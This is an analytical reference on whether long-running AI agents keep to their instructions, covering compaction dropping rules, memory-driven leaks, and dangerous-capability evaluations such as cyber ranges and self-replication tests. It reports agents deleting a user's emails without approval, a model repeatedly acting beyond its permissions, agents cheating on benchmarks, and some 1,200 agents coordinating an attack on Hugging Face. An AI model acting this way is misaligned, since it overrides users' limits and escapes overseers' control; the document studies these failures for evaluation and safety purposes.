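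Tests probably don't explain the whole difference. Anthropic points out that migrations also suit agents because the old code serves as a detailed specification and many agents can work on separate files at once. Nobody has run the Bun port with the same rulebook but without tests, so it's unknown how much the tests alone contributed.

Harmful projects also differ in how easily an agent can check its work. A hacker's agent can often find out within seconds whether a stolen password works, even if its notes are wrong. Checking a weapon may require a physical test that is slow, dangerous and hard to interpret, as it was for the rocket builders in Yemen. An agent with the same memory might therefore get much further with an intrusion than with a weapons project.

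### Lost state or poor judgement?

Most of the failures in these accounts look like poor judgement. The vending agents misread emails they could probably still see. The research agents abandoned good ideas within hours, and the agents on the Bun project wrote empty functions because they took an instruction too literally.

Lost state best explains one of the five problems that Kirgis and colleagues identified. Early in the runs, the agents acknowledged rules about paper length and exploration time, but they later ignored them. Both papers were too long for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to follow the rules to compaction and to worse recall in a crowded context window. They didn't test this explanation, for example by repeating the rules after each compaction.

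A bug in OpenClaw kept crashing sessions, so the researchers changed the harness to start a new session and point the agent back to its project files. These resets happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other. The researchers saw no difference in the quality of the papers or the kinds of failure, and concluded that the resets hadn't mattered much. But with two runs on different questions, only a very large effect would have shown up.

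In a further run, having the instructions constantly available wasn't enough to make the research good. Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where the agent read a file with nearly all the instructions on every turn. It still ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

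Some failures could have either cause. When Carlini's agents broke old features while adding new ones, they may not have known why an earlier session had written the code as it did, or the program may have become too complicated for Opus 4.6. Researchers can see from a log that an agent broke something, but they can't easily tell what it would have done with one more piece of information. An oracle condition like those in the memory tests could help separate these causes, but none of the long runs included one.

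Lost state may also look rarer than it is because the engineers worked hard to make it harmless. They gave new sessions fresh error lists and small tasks, so an agent needed to know little about earlier work. The same model might lose its place much more often in a project not organised this way.

### Who ran the projects, and which ones became public

Published successes are a selected sample. Anthropic, which sells the model that did the work, says its developers migrated ten software packages in a month, but it doesn't say how many migrations they started and abandoned. Its guide says the worst outcome is now that a developer deletes the attempt and tries again, and developers rarely publish attempts they deleted. Carlini's account is more useful here because he also reports that earlier models fell short on the same project. For example, Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large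 test suites, but not one that could compile any large real program.

The failures aren't a random sample either. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and the team acknowledges that this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the logs. They published the reviews, and the logs for one of the papers, so that others could check their work.

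The supervisors may also have kept part of the project state in their heads. Sumner had worked on Bun for five years and started it by translating a program from one programming language to another by hand. He knew what the finished program should do and which workarounds looked suspicious, and he remembered what had gone wrong the day before. As long as he was watching, the agents' files didn't need to include any of this. The Bun port is therefore strong evidence of what an expert can do with a large team of agents, but much weaker evidence of what the agents could do alone or with a novice in charge.

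## Do agents keep to their instructions as runs lengthen and memory builds up?

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied acknowledged the rules on paper length early in their runs but later ignored them. They could have written a shorter paper, so this was a failure of behaviour more than ability. Similarly, the website agent could move all 600 pages perfectly and still put customer records on the test server. A test that counted only finished pages would give it full marks.

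An agent that forgets its limits is a problem mainly for people who rely on those limits to control it when it runs unsupervised, and for evaluators who want to know whether good behaviour in a short test will last into the third week of a project. A criminal using the agent may not mind if it forgets them.

### How a limit gets lost

Suppose the shop owner states her rule about customer records once, on the first morning. By the afternoon, the rule is still in the context window, but thousands of lines of page code have come after it, and the model may give it less weight. When the harness compacts the context on Wednesday, the summary may leave the rule out.

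The rule can also be missing from the notes that the agent reads in a new session. In its entry for 11 March, the agent wrote only that the goal and limits were unchanged and referred to the entry for 4 March. If the harness loads just the latest entry, the agent won't know what the limits are in the next session unless it opens the older one.

### What summaries leave out

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise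 any deletions.

In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary included the instruction to get approval in only 25 sessions, and the agent broke it in two of those (8 percent). Where the summary left the instruction out, the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of 75 sessions (about 37 percent).

Repeating the instruction in the user's first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails, so a repeated instruction would have conflicted with the agent's only record of its task.

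The "continue" message came only after compaction, so it could account for part of the increase. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, avoided this problem by making the same request with and without compaction. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, let them do other work, and then asked for something the rule prohibited. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of runs. When they had never been given a rule, they did what it would have prohibited in 47 percent of runs.

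When a summary omitted the rule, GLM-5.1 broke it 60 percent of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the figure fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the missing text caused the violations, at least in that model. Which model wrote the summary also mattered. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs with its own summaries and in 53 percent with summaries by a DeepSeek model.

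Compaction mostly affected rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. The owner's ban on customer records probably falls in between, because a model might hesitate over private data without being told, but wouldn't know that this shop had ruled out the test server.

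Where the rule was stored mattered too. A rule in a user's message lost much of its effect, but a rule in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the harness in this test kept outside compaction, lost none.

Chen's sessions were short, and summaries were limited to 15 words. When Chen raised the limit to 300 words, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23 to 88 percent, and violations fell from 28 to 7 percent. The short sessions are also weak evidence on whether a rule loses its effect when it is still in the context window but hundreds of thousands of tokens back. Chen cites a separate study by Gamage, who found that instructions not to do something become less effective as a conversation gets longer, and attributed this to the length of the context, not compaction.

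### Rules that disappear while the score stays the same

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on much longer tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new version from the old one. The harness prompted for summaries that preserved the user's constraints.

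On average, the first summary still dropped about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary started from the previous one, and nothing restored a missing rule. The models differed widely:

| Model | Average number of the three rules missing from a summary |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on this benchmark whether the harness compacted early or late, so an evaluator who looked only at the scores would not have noticed that the rules were disappearing. The agents could read their own files to learn how far the program had got, but none of those files contained the rules.

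Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. The next summary omitted 6 percent of instructions about what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work, and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. They suggest a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the work. An agent can continue without a prohibition, but it may then do what it was told not to do.

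Overall, the summaries in those real sessions kept 81 percent of users' instructions, compared with an average of only 17 percent across a larger set of tests by Wang and colleagues. But many of the instructions in the real sessions described the product, and Wang and colleagues didn't count instructions of that kind. They also used mostly smaller models, and many of their long contexts were separate conversations on similar topics joined together, so an instruction from the first conversation could look irrelevant by the end. A strong model on a real project probably loses closer to one in three instructions about limits and working methods, although 44 sessions are a small sample.

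A simple fix worked well in the controlled tests. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any limits into a separate list and attach the list to each summary. The list kept more than 90 percent of the limits. When the main model had to choose between two actions, one of which broke a limit, the list raised its accuracy from about 54 percent, little better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 percent.

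### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The model, which had already disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, repeatedly acted beyond its permissions during limited, monitored use within the company. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this behaviour before the model went into use, so the company paused access.

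OpenAI then found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It trained the model specifically to remember them, and says the resulting model stayed aligned with users' wishes through longer runs. It also turned the failures into new tests, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. The company restored limited access and reported no serious problems over the next several weeks.

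The account has no figures, and it leaves out how long the runs were, how often the model lost an instruction, and whether the instruction was still in the context window or had been dropped from a summary. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the memory training contributed to the later good behaviour. But the account is useful evidence that a serious developer's tests can miss failures that appear in longer use, and that training can improve a model's memory for instructions.

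### Memory from unrelated work

Even an agent that keeps all its instructions may behave differently after months of work, because its memory fills up with material from other jobs. Suppose the website agent also works for a florist and has stored the prices she pays her suppliers. When the furniture shop's owner asks what other small shops pay for stock, the agent includes the florist's figures in its answer. Nobody attacked the system, and the florist's figures were in memory for a good reason.

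In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how such problems grow. They let an office assistant build up memory from a series of harmless tasks. At regular intervals, they froze the memory and gave the assistant the same set of test requests, which never entered its memory. An agent with no memory answered the same requests for comparison. The researchers counted a violation only if the assistant gave an unsafe answer, the agent without memory gave a safe one, and the unsafe content came from memory.

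Comparing agents with and without memory was necessary because the work itself can get riskier over time. In one preliminary run, an agent worked through an Enron employee's emails from January 2000 to August 2001, as the energy company headed for collapse. Violations accumulated both with and without memory, partly because the emails became more frequent and more sensitive. Someone who only counted violations over time would have blamed memory for some of these violations.

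Even when the requests stayed the same, violations usually rose as memory grew. In simulated medical and university offices, several memory systems that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30 to 50 percent. A system that favoured recent material often stayed between 10 and 20 percent. Shuffling the order of the earlier tasks didn't remove the trend, so the memory's contents seem to have mattered more than their order.

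Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that at least one memory system had already failed in a trial run, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary assistant would cause harm. A random sample of requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

They also tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as programming agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. Each agent got 20 routine jobs that might involve reading passwords or other credentials but never required revealing them. They first filled its memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless conversations between developers and an agent. Violations rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, most steeply for Haiku 4.5 and least for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10 percent on OpenClaw and 30 percent on SecLaw, equivalent to two and six of the 20 jobs.

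Twenty thousand tokens is a small part of these models' context windows, so the change began long before the windows filled up. Al-Tawaha and colleagues think the extra text drew attention away from safety instructions, and repeated talk of configurations and services made handling credentials seem routine. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the added text both lengthened the context and covered related subjects. Adding the same amount of text about an unrelated subject would have helped to separate them.

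Stored experience can also affect whether a model refuses a request. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al.) found that experience from harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe in risky situations, because it mostly reinforced carrying out tasks. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al.) found that harmless personal memories could lead models to treat harmful requests as legitimate. A test that starts with an empty memory may therefore overstate how often a model would refuse a user it had worked with for months.

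### A record shared by 1,200 agents

An agent's memory can also include text written by other agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

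This shared record let at least one agent continue another's work. On 9 July, a new agent announced that it had the same task as an agent already using the record, with much more of its budget left, and asked for the older agent's full notes. The older agent posted a file of its findings and projects. The new agent then skipped a check because the notes showed that the older agent had already done it. It later coordinated hundreds of other agents. Messages also stayed in the record when a reset returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state.

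Nobody had designed a harness for this handoff, but the conditions were favourable because the two agents had the same task and nearly all the agents involved were copies of one model. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, perhaps because the sender and reader had so much in common. A different model, or a person, might have understood much less from the same notes.

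METR describes this case in detail but doesn't count how many handoffs worked. It believes the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent would probably not have reached alone. But by 13 July the group hadn't found the general way of cheating on its tasks that it was looking for. METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous logs, and some of those agents made mistakes.

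The record contained plans and requests as well as findings. Agents gave one another assignments, which METR notes the recipients may have treated as instructions. More than 90 percent of the agents already using the record when the attack began soon joined the attack. An agent that resumes from a shared record can therefore adopt a new goal that conflicts with its original limits, even if those limits are still in its context.

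### Forgetting, persistence or more chances to go wrong?

If an agent breaks a limit because it has lost the text of that limit, restoring the text should fix the problem. It did so completely in Chen's edited summaries and partly in the inbox experiment. OpenAI's result from training its model to remember instructions also supports this explanation, but less clearly.

Forgetting doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been told which method to use, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, cheating started before the first compaction, so lost rules don't explain when it began either. The researchers suggest that cheating could instead cause rules to be lost, since a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

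Stronger persistence fits these cases better. OpenAI says its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so an agent that kept trying had few options besides cheating. This comparison is informal, though. A cleaner test would give several models the same impossible task, keep the restrictions visible throughout, and record which models stopped.

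Longer runs also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent has a constant one in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step. It would break at least one rule in about 5 percent of runs lasting 50 steps and 63 percent of runs lasting 1,000. An evaluator who compared only whole runs might conclude that the agent's behaviour had deteriorated, even though its chance of breaking a rule at each step had not changed.

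Chen and Al-Tawaha and colleagues largely ruled this out in their experiments by giving agents the same requests under each condition. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports how often violations occurred per step or per hour, so it's unclear how many of the violations by long-running agents are due to run length alone. Persistence is also hard to separate from opportunity in real use, because an agent that keeps going after a setback takes more steps than one that stops, and so has more chances to break its instructions.

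The remedies differ too. Copying the limits into every summary is easy and should help an agent that would otherwise lose them, but it won't stop one that has read the rule and is working around it. That takes training, stricter controls on what the agent can access, or a monitor that follows the whole run, since each step may look acceptable on its own.

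## Which dangerous-capability tests include resets, handoffs or waiting?

An evaluator can see an agent lose a rule in compaction only if the test runs long enough to trigger compaction. Some recent tests of hacking ability run that long. Tests that include handoffs or waiting seem much rarer. The clearest example of waiting is a biology trial that lasted weeks, but people kept track of the project.

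The way evaluators report length makes this easy to miss, because a test can contain 20-hour tasks without any agent working for 20 hours.

### Task length and running time

Agents usually finish METR's tasks several times faster than people do, which METR says is largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go, and they have less to look up. Taking fewer actions also puts less text into an agent's context window, so a long task may not fill the window even once.

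Suppose a person would need 20 hours to break into a test network, and an agent works five times as fast. If the agent starts at 9 a.m., it finishes at 1 p.m. The work is difficult, but very little changes around the agent in those four hours. Nobody changes a password, and the developer doesn't replace the model.

METR requires a long task to be a single connected piece of work. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Later steps in its long tasks should therefore depend on earlier ones, unlike most of the extortionist's break-ins. But if the whole attempt fits in the context window, the agent can look back at what it did.

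A task that counts as short can still involve waiting. Transferring the furniture shop's web address would count as perhaps a ten-minute task, but the wait for the registrar was one of the points where the website agent could most easily have gone wrong.

### METR's time-horizon suite

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

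In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks. It raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Five of the 228 tasks (not necessarily the same five) take 16 hours or longer.

The January release gave these horizons, among others:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
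|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the values for recent models are now somewhat lower. In the January data, the horizon doubled about every 196 days measured from 2019, but every 89 days measured from 2024.

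The suite soon had too few hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated", and when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite therefore provides little evidence about a project that would take a person three weeks, even one without interruptions.

The choice of tasks also affects the figures. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 on the new one. The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts, and finds that accounting for failed ones raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of his analysis, so the estimated speed of progress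 is more reliable than any single horizon.

METR's standard method also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed 26 models' results on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as evaluators add longer tasks.

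METR's descriptions of the suite contain little detail on how agents get through a long task. METR runs each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time, and picks a harness that suits the model. The harnesses it lists include Claude Code and Codex, which can both compact their context, so compaction may well have happened in some runs. The published horizons don't separate those runs from the others.

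METR's infrastructure often breaks, and some runs then need restarting. Restarting is reasonable if the aim is to measure how hard a task the model can do. But crashes also interrupt real projects, where an agent would have to work out what had survived and carry on from there.

The tasks are also more forgiving than real projects. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list of the differences from METR's own paper. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes heavily. An intruder, by contrast, can lose weeks of access by setting off one alarm. Still, a model that can finish a coherent eight-hour programming task can clearly do more than one that fails at eight minutes, so Witkin goes too far when he concludes that it is hard to say what of substance we learn from the benchmark. His objection to reading the graph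 as a forecast of what AI will do in the world is more convincing.

### Simulated network attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on *cyber ranges*, practice networks that an agent can attack safely. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

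Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

This range is a better test of continuity than a single hacking puzzle, because an agent may need a password it found much earlier. For a 2026 paper on multi-step attacks, AISI ran seven models on The Last Ones and on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A single agent carried out each attack, with a budget of 10 million or 100 million tokens. The harness compacted the conversation when it filled about 80 percent of the context window.

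The agent's tools included Mythic, a program that security testers use to control the computers they have broken into. Programs of this kind keep a list of those computers, so this part of the project state survives even if a summary leaves it out. A good score therefore reflects the tools as well as the agent's memory. Including Mythic doesn't make the test unrealistic, since real attackers use similar programs.

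A budget of 100 million tokens sounds like enough for dozens of compactions, but it may not be. At every step, the harness normally sends the model the whole context again, and a total token count usually includes all this rereading. Take an agent with a 200,000-token window that adds 1,000 tokens at each step, and suppose each compaction leaves a summary of 10,000 tokens. The numbers are invented, but they give an idea of the scale:

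| Budget | Context window | Compactions before the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 200,000 tokens | 0 |
| 100 million tokens | 200,000 tokens | 7 |
| 100 million tokens | 1 million tokens | 0 |

A test can therefore include compaction for one model and not for another, even with the same task and budget. An evaluator has to count how often compaction happened, because it can't be inferred from the human hours or the token budget. Carlini's compiler project, with nearly 2,000 sessions, went far beyond any of these tests.

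Older and newer models alike did substantially better when AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, each gave them much larger budgets than usual on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or something similar to keep the history within a fixed window. So agents can make useful progress over runs that are too long for most tests, and an evaluator who stops early may underestimate them. These results don't show how much the agents lost in compaction. To measure that, AISI would need to compare the same attacks with a good summary, a poor one and the full history.

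*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reports less impressive results for long attacks on a separate set of ranges. Current systems could exploit real flaws in websites and move through networks like a company's, but they struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in, and their results varied a lot from one run to the next. Lost state could cause both problems, but so could poor judgement or luck in which weakness the agent tried first.

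### Tests of separate steps

Many other dangerous-capability tests are component tests. For example, OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were largely written questions, including some about laboratory protocols and how to fix them when they go wrong. A model can answer such a question in one session, without needing anything from an earlier one. The tests can show whether the model knows what to do about a failed experiment, but not whether it would remember the failure a week later.

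AISI's RepliBench tests self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. It divides this into obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying the model's files out of the developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running for a long time. In the first results, from 2025, models could do many of the parts but had trouble setting up a copy that would keep running reliably.

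The last part mostly tests whether an agent can build something that lasts. An agent might need only ten minutes to write a program that restarts itself whenever the computer does. To find out whether the copy would still be pursuing the same goal a month later, after many context resets and some unpaid bills, someone would have to leave it running in a closed environment.

### Weeks in a biology laboratory

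*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-participant trial mentioned at the start of this reference. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience to work in a physical laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

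The trial was also unusually careful. Hong and colleagues registered their plans in advance, had independent judges assess the work, and settled the statistical analysis before they learned who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the whole workflow. In the AI group, 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. That works out to four people against five, which is no evidence of a difference in either direction. It is also only weak evidence that AI made no difference, because a trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect a doubling of the completion rate.

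The separate tasks were more informative because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although a modest benefit fits the data best.

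This trial involved real waiting, which the cyber tests seem to lack. Cells take days to grow, and a mistake may become visible only after the next stage fails. But the participants remembered what had happened, such as which dish they had contaminated, and decided when to come back and check. If a participant opened a new chat, the model needed only the information that person chose to type.

The trial is therefore good evidence about a criminal who keeps notes, but weak evidence about an agent managing a laboratory project alone for weeks.

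### The tests side by side

| Test | Length in human time | Running time or token budget | Compaction or reset | Handoff | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon suite, version 1.1 | 31 of 228 tasks take 8 hours or more | Limits on tokens and time, size not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| The Last Ones | About 20 hours (estimate) | 10 or 100 million tokens | Compaction near 80% of the window | No, one agent throughout | Unclear |
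| AISI's cyber tasks with larger budgets | Varies by task | 50 million tokens | Compaction | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | Weeks, including waits | Weeks | Unclear, but people kept the project state | Unclear | Yes, for cells to grow |

AISI added compaction to the tests in its two rows so that agents could use a larger budget, and the score measures how far they get with compaction. That is the right choice for finding out how dangerous a model is today, since an attacker would use compaction too. But if an agent stops at step 18, we can't tell from the score alone whether it lost a password when its context was summarized or couldn't work out step 19.

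Compaction is also the mildest break, because the agent's environment stays the same. None of these tests appears to stop an agent halfway, start a different one with only the first agent's notes, and measure how much worse the second one does. The coding handoff studies described earlier do this for ordinary software, where a failure harms nobody and evaluators can repeat the test cheaply.

Some of the best evidence on resets in a test lasting days came by accident, from the harness bug that kept restarting Kirgis and colleagues' agents. They were testing the agents on AI research, which matters for dangerous capabilities mainly because it could speed up the development of more capable systems.

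### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR replaced its saturated task suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new evidence on whether public models can speed up AI research. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

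In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the six-day research test, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

These additions address the old suite's short tasks and its reliance on automatic scoring. But making a task longer doesn't necessarily add interruptions. If a fast agent with a large context window can finish a month of human work in a weekend, it may go through few context resets, and it won't have to wait three weeks for a supplier to deliver unless the evaluator writes that delay into the task.

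OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures from the company's own research work, where some waiting is hard to avoid. It estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 35 percent for launching them.

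Monitoring is probably the closest match in these figures to a waiting period, because the agent has nothing to do for long stretches and then has to notice when something goes wrong. The high success rate suggests that agents can already handle some waits well, at least in a system that constantly produces new measurements. An agent waiting for a registrar, or for a culture to grow in another laboratory, may not get such a stream of data. It would have to decide for itself when to check and what might have changed.

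## Can results from single-session tests be extended to projects of many sessions?

Evaluators can rarely watch an agent work alone on a harmful project for weeks, so they extrapolate from shorter tests. The simplest way is to multiply success rates. If an agent finishes a day's work nine times out of ten, it should finish two days' work in a row 81 percent of the time. That is correct only if the agent is equally likely to fail on both days and loses nothing overnight.

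### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results roughly follow this pattern. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a skilled person would need. Its success rate then halves over a fixed length of task, much as a radioactive sample decays, and the half-life is the 50 percent time horizon. An agent with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

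2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the probability that the agent completes it. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete 50 percent of 16-hour tasks, 25 percent of 32-hour tasks and 18 percent of 40-hour tasks.

The formula also predicts that an agent will reach 80 percent success on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its 50 percent horizon, and 99 percent only on tasks about one-seventieth as long. METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 59 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the margin of error.

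Ord's suggested explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task. This would mean that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes. The people METR timed did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 0.4 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord thought people might be better at correcting errors, or the average might combine strong and weak performers.

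### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The formula fits Claude Mythos Preview less well. METR put an early version's 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more, so its 80 percent horizon should be at least five hours. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a second-hand account from Blockchain.News, puts it at just over three hours.

Some of the mismatch may come from how METR measures time horizons. Its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than sixteen hours, and METR warns that its 50 and 80 percent horizons aren't independent, because it reads both off one simple curve.

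But differences between tasks could produce the same mismatch even if the agent's failure rate never changed during a task. As an invented example, suppose half of all tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 5 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The agent's average success rate would be 80 percent on tasks of about 3.4 hours and 50 percent on tasks of 16 hours. The hard tasks lower the average even on short tasks, and most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

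Tasks seem to vary widely in how reliably an agent can complete them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50 percent success rate across a set of tasks doesn't mean that the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing each one.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), relies on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a slightly more flexible formula:

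2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original formula. If k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into the task. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80 percent horizon of about 2.4 hours, so the figures reported for Mythos Preview fall between the two formulas' predictions.

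The curve alone can't show which explanation is right. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mix of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced METR's curve whenever its 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. Tasks on which the agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on could have produced the same curve.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether a model's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. A model that succeeds half the time overall might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest. Two attempts at the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time in the first case and half the time in the second. Zhao used this kind of comparison on METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in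 any model. For five leading models in the older data, the results pointed to a rising failure rate. Most leading models in the newer data showed the same pattern, but it disappeared when Zhao included only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones, which nobody has verified.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that failures accelerate on longer runs, with success collapsing in as few as 16 steps when agents direct themselves. This is hard to reconcile with its projections, in which the success rate falls only from 42 percent at 8 steps to 24 percent at 100, much more slowly than even a constant failure rate would imply.

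The disagreement has large consequences for a project split into sessions. If the failure rate falls because the agent has found its way around the problem, a context reset might put it back at the risky beginning. Here is what each explanation implies for a 40-hour project and an agent with a 16-hour horizon, assuming the agent loses no information between sessions:

| Explanation | One long run | Twenty two-hour sessions |
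|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 18% | 18% |
| Failure rate falls during a run (k = 0.6) and starts again after each reset | 30% | 2% |
| Half the projects are hard and half are easy, as in the example above | 38% on average | 38% on average |

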